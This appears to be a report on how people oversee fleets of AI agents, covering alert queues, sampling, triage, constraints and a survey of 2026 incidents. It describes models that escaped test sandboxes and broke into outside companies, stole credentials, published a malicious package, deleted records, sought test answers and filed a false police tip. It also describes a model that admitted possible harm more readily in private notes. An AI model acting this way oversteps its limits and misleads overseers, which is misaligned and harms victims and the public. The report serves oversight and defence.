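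The response can also become stricter in stages. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a model examines doubtful tool calls. If the model classifies a call as the result of a prompt injection, the harness blocks it, restores a checkpoint and withdraws the agent's access to the riskiest tools. The agent can regain access after a period without problems. The whole system, which also filters the agent's input, cut the success rate of attacks by about 42% on average compared with no protection. Many attacks still succeeded, so an operator couldn't rely on the system alone.

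### Preserving evidence before ending the process

Ending a process erases its memory, and many agents run in temporary environments that disappear along with their files. An abrupt loss of power can also corrupt logs, as Perez notes. If the operator kills the notes agent immediately, the company may never learn whether the key left its systems or which document contained the instructions.

The operator should usually pause the agent first. If data may still be leaving, the operator should also block the agent's outside connections but keep the route to the log server open, because the harness sends event rows in batches and the latest batch may still be on the machine.

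The operator can then copy:

- the text in the model's current input, including the document it read
- the harness's list of unfinished calls
- the running processes, scheduled jobs and open connections
- the machine's memory and disk, which may contain scripts or keys that no log recorded

The copy will contain secrets, so few people should have access to it. The operator should also note the time of each intervention, because an investigator could otherwise mistake a blocked connection for something the agent did.

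The operator should end the process only after copying the evidence, and it makes sense to keep the agent's configuration. When retiring agents, IT Brew advises deactivating them without deleting them and archiving their prompts and context. The operator can replace the cloud key before the copying finishes, because doing so doesn't destroy any of this evidence.

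## Supervisor capacity: whether human review keeps pace with agent activity

On many shifts, several alerts will be open at once, and the alert for the agent that most needs stopping may be third in line. How long it waits depends on how fast alerts arrive and how fast the operator clears them. Engineers worked out this relationship for telephone exchanges about a century ago.

### Review as a queue

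Let λ be the average number of alerts that arrive in a day, and μ the number that one operator could clear in a day of continuous work. The utilisation, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of the operator's time that alerts take up. If ρ is above 1, alerts arrive faster than the operator can clear them.

The simplest model, with a single reviewer, assumes that:

- alerts arrive independently, at a constant average rate
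- the operator handles them one at a time, in order of arrival
- review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones

Once such a queue has settled down, it grows from *n* open alerts to *n* + 1 as often as it shrinks back. Each length is therefore ρ times as likely as the one below it, which makes the average number of open alerts ρ/(1 − ρ). In any stable queue, that average also equals λ multiplied by the mean time an alert stays open. Dividing by λ gives:

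mean time to finish an alert = 1/(μ − λ)

This includes both the wait and the review. At ten minutes per alert, μ is 144 alerts a day. The table applies the formula to the fleet's alert counts from the section on base rates, plus a middle case with a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

| False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Utilisation | Mean time to finish an alert | Calls the agent makes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
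| 0.1% | 31 | 22% | 13 minutes | about 6 |
| 0.4% | 118 | 82% | 55 minutes | about 28 |
| 1% | 291 | 202% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

In the middle case the operator has 18% of the day free, yet an average alert waits 45 minutes before anyone looks at it, because alerts arrive irregularly. If one came exactly every 12 minutes and each took exactly ten minutes to handle, none would wait. Real alerts bunch together, and a busy operator needs a long time to work through each bunch. Averages also don't show the longest delays. In this model, one alert in 20 takes more than 38 minutes to finish at 31 alerts a day, and more than two and three-quarter hours at 118.

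At 291 alerts a day, the backlog grows by 147 a day. After a week, a new alert has more than 1,000 others ahead of it and waits another week for review, during which its agent makes over 5,000 more calls.

If the fleet grew to 160 agents and the detector's false-positive rate stayed at 0.1%, the same formula gives about 124 alerts a day, with each taking over an hour to resolve, including the wait. With 200 agents, one operator could no longer keep up.

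### How real queues differ

Some of the model's assumptions overstate delays. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the average wait at 118 alerts a day would halve, and an alert would take about 33 minutes in all. Other assumptions understate delays. An operator who loses half the shift to meetings, meals and repairs can review only 72 alerts a day (μ = 72). At 31 alerts a day, each would then take an average of 35 minutes, including the wait, and 118 a day would be more than the operator could review. Alerts are also not independent. If one poisoned web page sets off 12 at once, the operator finishes the last of them two hours later.

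Handling urgent alerts first protects some of them from the backlog. If the operator stopped other work for the four pages a day that the severity score selects, each would take just over ten minutes, even with the detector raising 291 alerts a day. The other alerts would still pile up, including about one real alert a day that the score had ranked too low.

Most companies would gain more from a better detector than from hiring more operators. Two operators working at the same time could clear 288 alerts a day, three fewer than they receive. A third would bring the mean time down to about 15 minutes, but keeping three people on duty around the clock takes about 13 full-time staff, to supervise 40 agents that produce fewer than three real alerts a day.

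The model also treats μ as fixed, but people work faster under pressure. An operator who spent one minute on each alert could handle all 291 with a mean response time of 75 seconds. The evidence on alert fatigue suggests that this operator would mostly be clicking "dismiss", even though the response times would look excellent. A short queue indicates good supervision only if another check, such as planted test alerts, shows that operators still read the alerts they close.

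### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers approached the same problem from the other side, by asking how many machines one person can run. In the early 2000s Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined *neglect time* as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Their example was a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. The other quantity is interaction time, which is how long the user needs to get the robot going again. The number of robots one person can run is the *fan-out*:

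fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can safely run for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention. Each agent takes up 10 minutes of a 40-minute cycle, so one person can handle four. The "plus one" is the agent the person is attending to while the other three run.

By this measure, 40 agents need ten people. For one operator to manage them all, the agents would have to run safely for six and a half hours at a time, or each check would have to take about 46 seconds. Improving either number helps, but the two are connected. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot that needs elaborate instructions may run longer and still take more of its user's time overall. Similarly, an agent that works alone all night leaves a much longer record to read in the morning.

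Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead count the robots a person keeps active and calculate the effort from the equation. If an operator keeps four agents running and each can run for 30 minutes, each agent takes ten minutes of attention, whatever the operator estimates. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use neglect tolerance to study how a robot's autonomy and interface affect the time its user has free for other robots.

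The formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can handle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common versions and found that both gave numbers that were too high. It separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its user *thinks* it can, and finds that people handle fewer robots as the gap between the two widens. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises the standard estimate for ignoring false alarms. False alarms matter a good deal for the fleet, where even the best-tuned detector so far sends the operator to a healthy agent about half the time.

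In everyday use, 84% of users run only one or two agents at a time, according to jellyfishresearch's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*. Users who run more than three still spend 80% of their time with a single agent. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running a company with five to 20 agents and managing about half a dozen on a good day. These people were directing the agents' work as well as checking it, so someone who only handles security alerts could cover more.

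### Where the comparison with robots fails

A language-model agent can be safer to neglect than a robot. As Danjou notes, a stalled agent waits, whereas a drone may fall out of the sky. The operator can return to the agent the next day and carry on from the same point, having lost only time.

For security, though, the comparison is too optimistic, because neglect time measures how long a machine keeps doing *useful* work, and a compromised agent may go on doing its job well. The notes agent opened the hostile document at 02:13:00 and contacted the unfamiliar host at 02:19:40. Its neglect time might have been days if measured by the quality of its summaries, but was under seven minutes if measured by what it could leak. Olsen and Goodrich saw a mild form of this problem in robots that head quickly towards their target and into a dead end.

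The fan-out formula also assumes that the operator can attend to the machines one at a time. Agents that share one model can all fail at once, for instance after an update or when they all read the same page, and an operator with a fan-out of four could then have 40 agents to attend to. The number of agents may also change, since many agents can start others. Fan-out is therefore more useful for planning how much work one person can direct than for deciding how many agents one person can keep safe.

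### How fast agent activity is growing

Few companies publish figures on how much work their agents do and how much of it people check. Anthropic is the main exception. Its study of its own workforce found that agents' combined working hours passed those of its employees in March 2026 and were six times as high by August, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (Financial Express) reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the company's research departments.

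The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents ("meta-work") rose from 10% to 22%. Even non-technical staff would need about half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Since they have other work to do, most of that output presumably goes unread.

The study also found that agents were waiting for a person during 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The wait provides some protection, because an agent does no harm while waiting, but it also limits productivity, which gives companies a strong reason to remove it. An agent that no longer stops for instructions produces several times as much activity in the same hours, while people's capacity to review that activity stays the same.

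Agents' actions have more serious effects too. The rise in "action" tools from 27% to 65% of downloads, mentioned at the start, comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools after they were downloaded. Downloads of software tools dominate the data, so the trend may not hold for agents in fields such as medicine or banking. It still matters for review, because a reviewer can leave a mistaken database search until the next morning with little harm, but not a mistaken payment. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as tools that control a browser or a whole computer, and a reviewer can tell very little from their names about what an agent did with them.

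The clearest case of review falling behind is Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments (see the section on alert fatigue). The company had gradually expanded its checks from a few classifiers to an automated review of every environment, but by spring 2026 faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them (λ > μ in the queue model).

The freeze in April stopped new work from arriving while Anthropic's staff rebuilt the review process, wrote a specification that every environment had to meet, and asked the people who had built the environments to test them. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before the company could use it again. This is probably the best example of a company slowing its own output so that review could catch up. However, it took a month, and some flawed environments still got through. Anthropic suspects that they contributed to its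 models' misbehaviour that summer.

### Watching risky agents more closely

Companies can also try to shorten the queue without a freeze, for example by sorting agents into risk tiers, as Srikumar and Nguyen recommend. Srikumar and Nguyen complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to watch based on the price of the sensors.

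Tiers can save a lot of time. Suppose ten of the fleet's 40 agents handle payments, customer data or cloud keys, and the operator reviews alerts only from those ten. If the detector raises 291 alerts a day, about 73 would reach the operator, who would finish each in 20 minutes on average. If the other 30 agents can do little serious harm, the operator loses little by ignoring them.

It is hard to know which agents belong in the top tier, since even the notes agent can read a cloud key. Tiers also go out of date. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, said in The Indian Express article *When AI agents slip the leash* that an agent's powers can grow step by step without anyone reassessing them. No single step looks like an incident. A program could compare each agent's current permissions with those it had when someone last chose its tier, and prompt a new decision when they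 differ. Every agent still needs the automated checks, because an attacker who knows about the tiers will look for an agent in the bottom one.

### Sampling

Network engineers handle excess traffic by recording only a fraction of it, for example one packet of data in every 1,000. This works well for large transfers. An agent that uploads 400 megabytes sends roughly 270,000 packets, so about 270 would appear in the sample. But an agent could leak a cloud key in only 20 packets, including those that set up the connection, and the sample would have a 98% chance of missing all of them.

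Reading a random sample of whole sessions also finds common problems quickly and rare ones slowly. Suppose the operator reads 20 of the fleet's 1,440 daily sessions, chosen at random, which takes three hours and 20 minutes. If an update has made the agents delete files unnecessarily in 5% of sessions, the operator has a 64% chance of seeing this on the first day and about a 95% chance within three days. If only three sessions a day are harmful, the operator will see one about every 24 days on average.

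A random sample is therefore a poor way to catch a particular theft. But it includes sessions that no rule or model flagged, which reviewers would not see through alerts. This makes it one of the few ways to learn what the detectors are missing, provided someone has time to read it properly.

### Letting machines sort the alerts

Machine triage, in which software decides which alerts a person should see, can greatly reduce the load on reviewers, as it has at Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before it ran and, in more than a billion decisions that month, blocked about one in 47,000. At that rate, the illustrative fleet would have about four blocked calls a week. A second system, which checks transcripts afterwards, flagged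 roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

At ten minutes per case, reviewing 50 cases a week takes a little over eight hours. Reviewing all 100,000 would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, and the company, which has about 3,500 people, could not realistically hire that many to replace the automated stages.

Those 50 are one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Only one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, so a person sees roughly one transcript in one or two million. Human review also seems to have grown more slowly than the agents' work. In June, people at Anthropic were reviewing roughly 30 summaries a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). If that figure counts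 the same thing as the 50 cases in August, human review grew by about two-thirds. Agents' working hours, meanwhile, rose from the same number as employees' in March to six times as many. The share of agents' work that people check has therefore probably fallen.

That may be fine if the software passes on the right 50, but this is hard to verify. A reviewer who reads 60 randomly chosen transcripts that the triage discarded and finds nothing wrong can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the discards were real problems, but 5% of 100,000 is 5,000 a week. Showing with the same confidence that the triage misses no more than 50 a week would take about 6,000 clean transcripts, or 1,000 hours of reading. A company could do that occasionally, but hardly every week. Testing the triage with planted cases takes less work but shows only whether it catches problems somebody has thought of.

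Automated triage works fastest when people are ready to review its results. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models reached the live internet during training by exploiting a configuration error. The company's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The team could therefore investigate while the training run was still going. The three-minute response implies that the review queue was nearly empty. OpenAI also chose to publicise this case, so it is better evidence of how quickly review can start than of how quickly it usually does.

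Delays at each stage add up. In June, OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents arrived about 30 minutes after a session ended, according to Help Net Security. By then, an agent's code could already be part of the company's software. If an alert from that review then joined the fleet's 13-minute queue, a person would finish handling it about 43 minutes after the session ended.

*The Final Bottleneck*, a developer's essay, expects that if machines review everything first, whatever reaches a person will already have passed the toughest check available. The person is then there mainly because someone has to be accountable. Human reviewers add somewhat more when they handle alerts, because triage sends them the cases that look worst and they often know things that no transcript contains, such as whether a colleague had agreed to an unusual test.

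### Slower agents and batched reviews

Olsen and Goodrich mention that the easiest way to increase a robot's neglect time is to slow it down. They consider this a poor choice when speed is the goal, but slowing agents down helps an overloaded reviewer more than one might expect. Suppose the fleet with 118 alerts a day runs at half speed. Alerts fall to 59 a day, and the time to finish reviewing each one falls from 55 minutes to 17. Each agent also makes only 15 calls an hour, so it makes about four calls before someone finishes reviewing its alert, less than a sixth of the 28 it makes at full speed.

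A more selective version pauses an agent when it raises an alert and restarts it after the review. The backlog then can't exceed 40 alerts, because a paused agent raises no more. At 31 alerts a day, the fleet would lose less than 1% of its working time. At 291, about half of the agents would be paused at any moment, typically for more than three hours. Supervisors would be just as overloaded, but the result would be idle agents, which managers notice quickly, rather than unread alerts, which they may miss.

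The obvious drawback is lost output, which competition makes hard to accept. One Anthropic employee described "eternal pressure" to work as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. But speed is less useful than it seems when people are the bottleneck. Danjou argues that agents working twice as fast just come back for decisions twice as often.

Batching makes review more efficient without slowing the agents. Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, recommends checking four agents in one sitting, because returning to each one separately means recalling its context again, which wastes time. If four of the ten minutes per alert go to remembering what an agent is for and finding its records, reviewing five alerts from the same agent together would take 34 minutes instead of 50. The operator could then clear about 212 alerts a day instead of 144. However, the first alert has to wait for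 the fifth, so batching suits finished work that has no effect until someone approves it, such as proposed code changes, but not urgent problems such as a stolen key.

### Constraining agents instead of watching them

The methods described so far help operators notice harmful actions in time. Another approach is to make fewer harmful actions possible. If the notes agent had been limited to hosts on an approved list, its attempt to contact the file-sharing site at 02:19:40 would have failed. The operator would still want to know about the attempt, but a ticket in the morning would be soon enough. Limits like these shorten the urgent queue because operators can review blocked actions later.

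Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems. It asks outside testers of its unreleased models to run cybersecurity tests in an isolated environment that connects only to the model, and to keep the access keys outside it. Before relying on this isolation, testers should have the model try to break out under close supervision. They should also check the settings before every test.

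Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is needed for failures that can't be predicted, because companies would have to predict failures to rely on constraints alone. They are replying to some people who conclude that companies should isolate agents and limit what they can do instead of monitoring them.

Their reply is only partly right. A rule that blocks one known bad site does depend on a prediction, but a rule that blocks every site except five also stops leaks to places nobody had thought of. For the second rule, the operator only has to predict which sites the agent needs, which is usually much easier. Monitoring depends on predictions too. Arora says that a monitoring system can be only as good as the boundary it checks against, and many organisations have never written down what their agents may do. The operator also needs time to read the alerts, and at 291 a day most of them would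 have no effect.

But constraints do fail in ways their designers didn't foresee. Anthropic found that it had relied mostly on a single layer, the configuration of its test environments, and some of those configurations were wrong. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a flaw nobody knew about. Limits also tend to loosen as staff grant exceptions to get work done. Help Net Security notes that these exceptions accumulate through decisions that each seem sensible.

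Even perfect limits can't prevent the harm an agent can do with access it needs. An agent that deploys websites must have a cloud key, and one that updates customers' files must be able to change them. No firewall will stop that second agent from changing the wrong customer's files. It makes sense to strictly limit everything an agent has no reason to do, and to save the operator's 144 reviews a day for actions that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

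## Incidents of 2026: what was recorded, who was told and how late

During 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents broke into outside systems or acted on real websites without permission. Most happened in tests rather than in customers' deployments, but the people running the tests also needed to find out what their agents were doing. The cases can be compared by whether anything recorded the action, whether anything raised an alert, who noticed first, how long that took, and what they could still do. When an agent affects another organisation, the operator and the victim may learn of the event at different times, so there are two detection delays to measure.

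### OpenAI's agent and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its tests had escaped an isolated environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent broke into several outside computers over five days to reach Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to its test (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The intrusion lasted five days, but the detection delay may have been shorter. Someone may have received an alert on the first day and failed to act on it, or nobody may have known until the end. The first case would call for a faster response, and the second for better detection.

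### A review of 141,006 test runs

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On Thursday 23 July, the company began reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's live systems. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and tried to contact the three victims. It published its account on 30 July.

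In these tests, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the connection was open without either company's knowledge.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to get further into that company's systems. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the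 company was real.

Anthropic had kept transcripts detailed enough to reconstruct all of this, but nobody had received an alert. The tests ran without the monitoring that the company applies to its released models, and the sampled reviews it used for most tests were unlikely to catch something this rare. Only six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, so a random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample a 47% chance.

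PyPI reacted fastest, and its security software removed the package within about an hour. But PyPI had no obvious way of knowing that the package came from one of Anthropic's tests, so the removal didn't alert anyone who could stop the run. The agent continued and was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

Anthropic took roughly 12 to 16 weeks to learn of the earliest break-ins, depending on when in April they happened. Almost all of that delay came before it started looking, and it then found the incidents in about a day. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed nothing. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but has no reason to do so until it knows about the theft.

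### What later reviews changed

In August the count rose to four. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to decide which transcripts to search, and the agent had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found them while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside review. The newly discovered break-in dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

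SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* explains that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the practice machine, which made its task impossible. The model tried eight times to exit the task and couldn't. It then looked for other ways to finish, attacked an outside organisation's machine, collected credentials and viewed one person's personal information. Software could easily have detected the repeated attempts to exit, and an alert could have reached a person before the attack began.

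Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that a task can be solved before running it, because agents given an impossible task often look for other targets. This check is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped in January, when the task became impossible only during the run.

Anthropic's assessment of 9 September also revised its explanation of the first three incidents. In July the company had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, mainly because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September it considered that reasoning biased. Anthropic acknowledges that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. In the experiment with separate copies of Mythos 5 described earlier, the copies judged 79% of the tool results to be signs of a real system. The model had clearly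 said so at about 1% of its actions during the run.

The July account also understated the harm by leaving out that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The research model's decision to stop became less reassuring when Anthropic reran parts of that episode and the model usually kept attacking.

The Mythos 5 transcript allows a rough estimate of how long a person watching live would have had to step in. In a run of about 1,880 actions, the model had decided to publish the package by about action 70 and published it at about action 1,400. Runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, that person would have had between seven and 24 hours.

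Asking the agent what it was doing would have been an unreliable check. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published it, it almost never did. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% against 13%).

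Adding a message that restated which systems were in scope worked better. In Anthropic's replays, the model stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. An operator watching live would therefore have had a good chance of stopping the model with a message at the right moment, though cutting its connection would have been safer.

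METR's agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and runs for an initial eight weeks. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. This breadth matters because the first search failed by leaving transcripts out.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its review, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects information about unsolved killings. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

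The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and making destructive submissions, but didn't rule out submitting forms. A monitor that looked only for clear breaches of those instructions might well have found none.

Anthropic had the transcript, and the police had the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Because it went to spam, the tip never reached investigators, which prevented most of the possible harm but also left the police unaware of it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it only after Anthropic told them where to look.

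Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the remaining dates from a police statement. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". By the time it told them, Anthropic had ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones, and the police had little left to do except check that nobody had broken into their systems. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on it before learning that a model had made it up.

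The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In another, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form, but submitted the real one when the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that it did this several times in the same evaluation, so an alert after the first submission might have prevented the others. Haiku 4.5 also submitted forms in a test that required it to stop before the last step, because it expected one more confirmation page. Other models ran commands on a university's server or obtained data that a website charged for.

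Anthropic rates the real-world impact of these cases as minimal and considers them much less severe than the break-ins. That seems fair for the cases it describes. But the tip did little harm because the police website sent it to spam, not because Anthropic caught it.

### The UK AI Security Institute and Meta

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, unlike in Anthropic's incidents.

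An alert for unexpected internet access would therefore not have helped. The monitor would have needed information about which systems the test covered. Anthropic now asks its partners to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt and to give the same information to a monitor that can end the run. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". A description can be wrong, as it was in Irregular's tests, and a model that finds the internet open may then conclude that what it sees isn't real.

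Meta had a much shorter incident in March, when an internal agent exposed data for about two hours. The detection delay was at most about two hours if somebody noticed the exposure and closed it, but it could have been much longer if the exposure ended for another reason.

### Recording, alerting, review and action

Missing records played little part in most of these incidents. They mattered more in the deletion of cluster jobs at Anthropic, described earlier, where more alerts or reviewers wouldn't have helped because the information didn't exist.

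Evidence of Anthropic's break-ins existed from the start, but no alert drew attention to it. At OpenAI in September, a person was reviewing an alert within 18 minutes of a model reaching the live internet. The gap between OpenAI's 18 minutes and Anthropic's 12 weeks is probably mainly because OpenAI had a monitor running on that work and Anthropic didn't. Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier to its tests. It also built tools to block the behaviour it reported in October, and these stopped every reported case when the company tried them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how the tools would handle new ones.

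Reviewers can also miss an incident because they search the right records for the wrong kind of behaviour. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had searched 481 million transcripts, including many from tests outside cybersecurity, and had found no further incident as severe as the four break-ins. It discovered the police tip almost three weeks later. A search designed to find break-ins may miss a model filling in a public web form, because that is not technically unauthorised.

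Once people at Anthropic knew about an incident, they stopped the tests quickly but took longer to tell the victims. Notification took three days in July, over a weekend, and nine days for the police tip. On 9 October the Trump administration announced that AI companies must notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Such a rule can shorten the time between discovery and notification, but for the police tip that interval was only nine of the 81 days.

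Anthropic's broadest response was to cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The cutoff makes some tests less realistic, but it works even when nobody is monitoring the tests.

### Why disclosed incidents can't give a detection rate

Nobody can calculate the detection rate, the share of incidents that people found, because nobody knows how many happened. The known cases could be nearly all of the incidents or one in a hundred. An expert interviewed by Reuters and cited by Mint suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed.

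The known incidents also depend heavily on where people looked. Anthropic began its first search because of OpenAI's disclosure, found the January break-in while preparing files for METR, and found the police tip during its continuing review of transcripts. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* notes that OpenAI, too, confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with government websites. Anthropic has more entries in the table below than any other organisation, partly because it searched its records and published what it found; a company that never searched would have none. Because Anthropic found its cases by reading transcripts, it could not have found an incident that left no transcript.

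The sample of delays is also biased. An incident from July that takes a year to surface can't appear in a comparison made in December, so the longest delays are missing. Many of the shortest are missing too, because companies have less reason to publicise an attempt that a monitor blocked within seconds.

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals live in an area without finding them all. They make two independent surveys, multiply the number of animals found in each, and divide by the number found in both. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins and its widest search found four, including the same three. The formula gives:

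3 × 4 / 3 = 4

This would suggest that no break-ins remain undiscovered. But the method requires independent surveys, and these searches weren't independent. Anthropic designed the second after learning what the first had missed, and both relied on AI models to examine transcripts, so both could have missed a type of incident that such models tend to overlook. Planted test cases, despite the limits described earlier, avoid the problem of the unknown total because the operator knows how many were planted.

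The delay in the table is the time until the operator knew, unless otherwise noted. A dash means the accounts above don't establish the answer.

| Incident | Recorded? | Alert to the operator? | Who noticed first | Delay | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during an Anthropic test, January | Yes | No | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | 6–8 months | Notify the victim and search more widely |
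| Three break-ins during Anthropic tests, from April | Yes | No | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | Stop further tests and warn the victims |
| OpenAI's agent and Hugging Face, July | Yes | — | — | — (the intrusion lasted five days) | — |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Yes, by both sides | No | Anthropic | 72 days; 81 for the police | End the test and tell the police |
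| UK AI Security Institute's test, reported in August | Yes | — | — | — | Report it and analyse the transcripts |
| Internet access during OpenAI training, September | Yes | Yes | A monitor | 15 minutes, then 3 until a person began reviewing | Investigate while the run continued |
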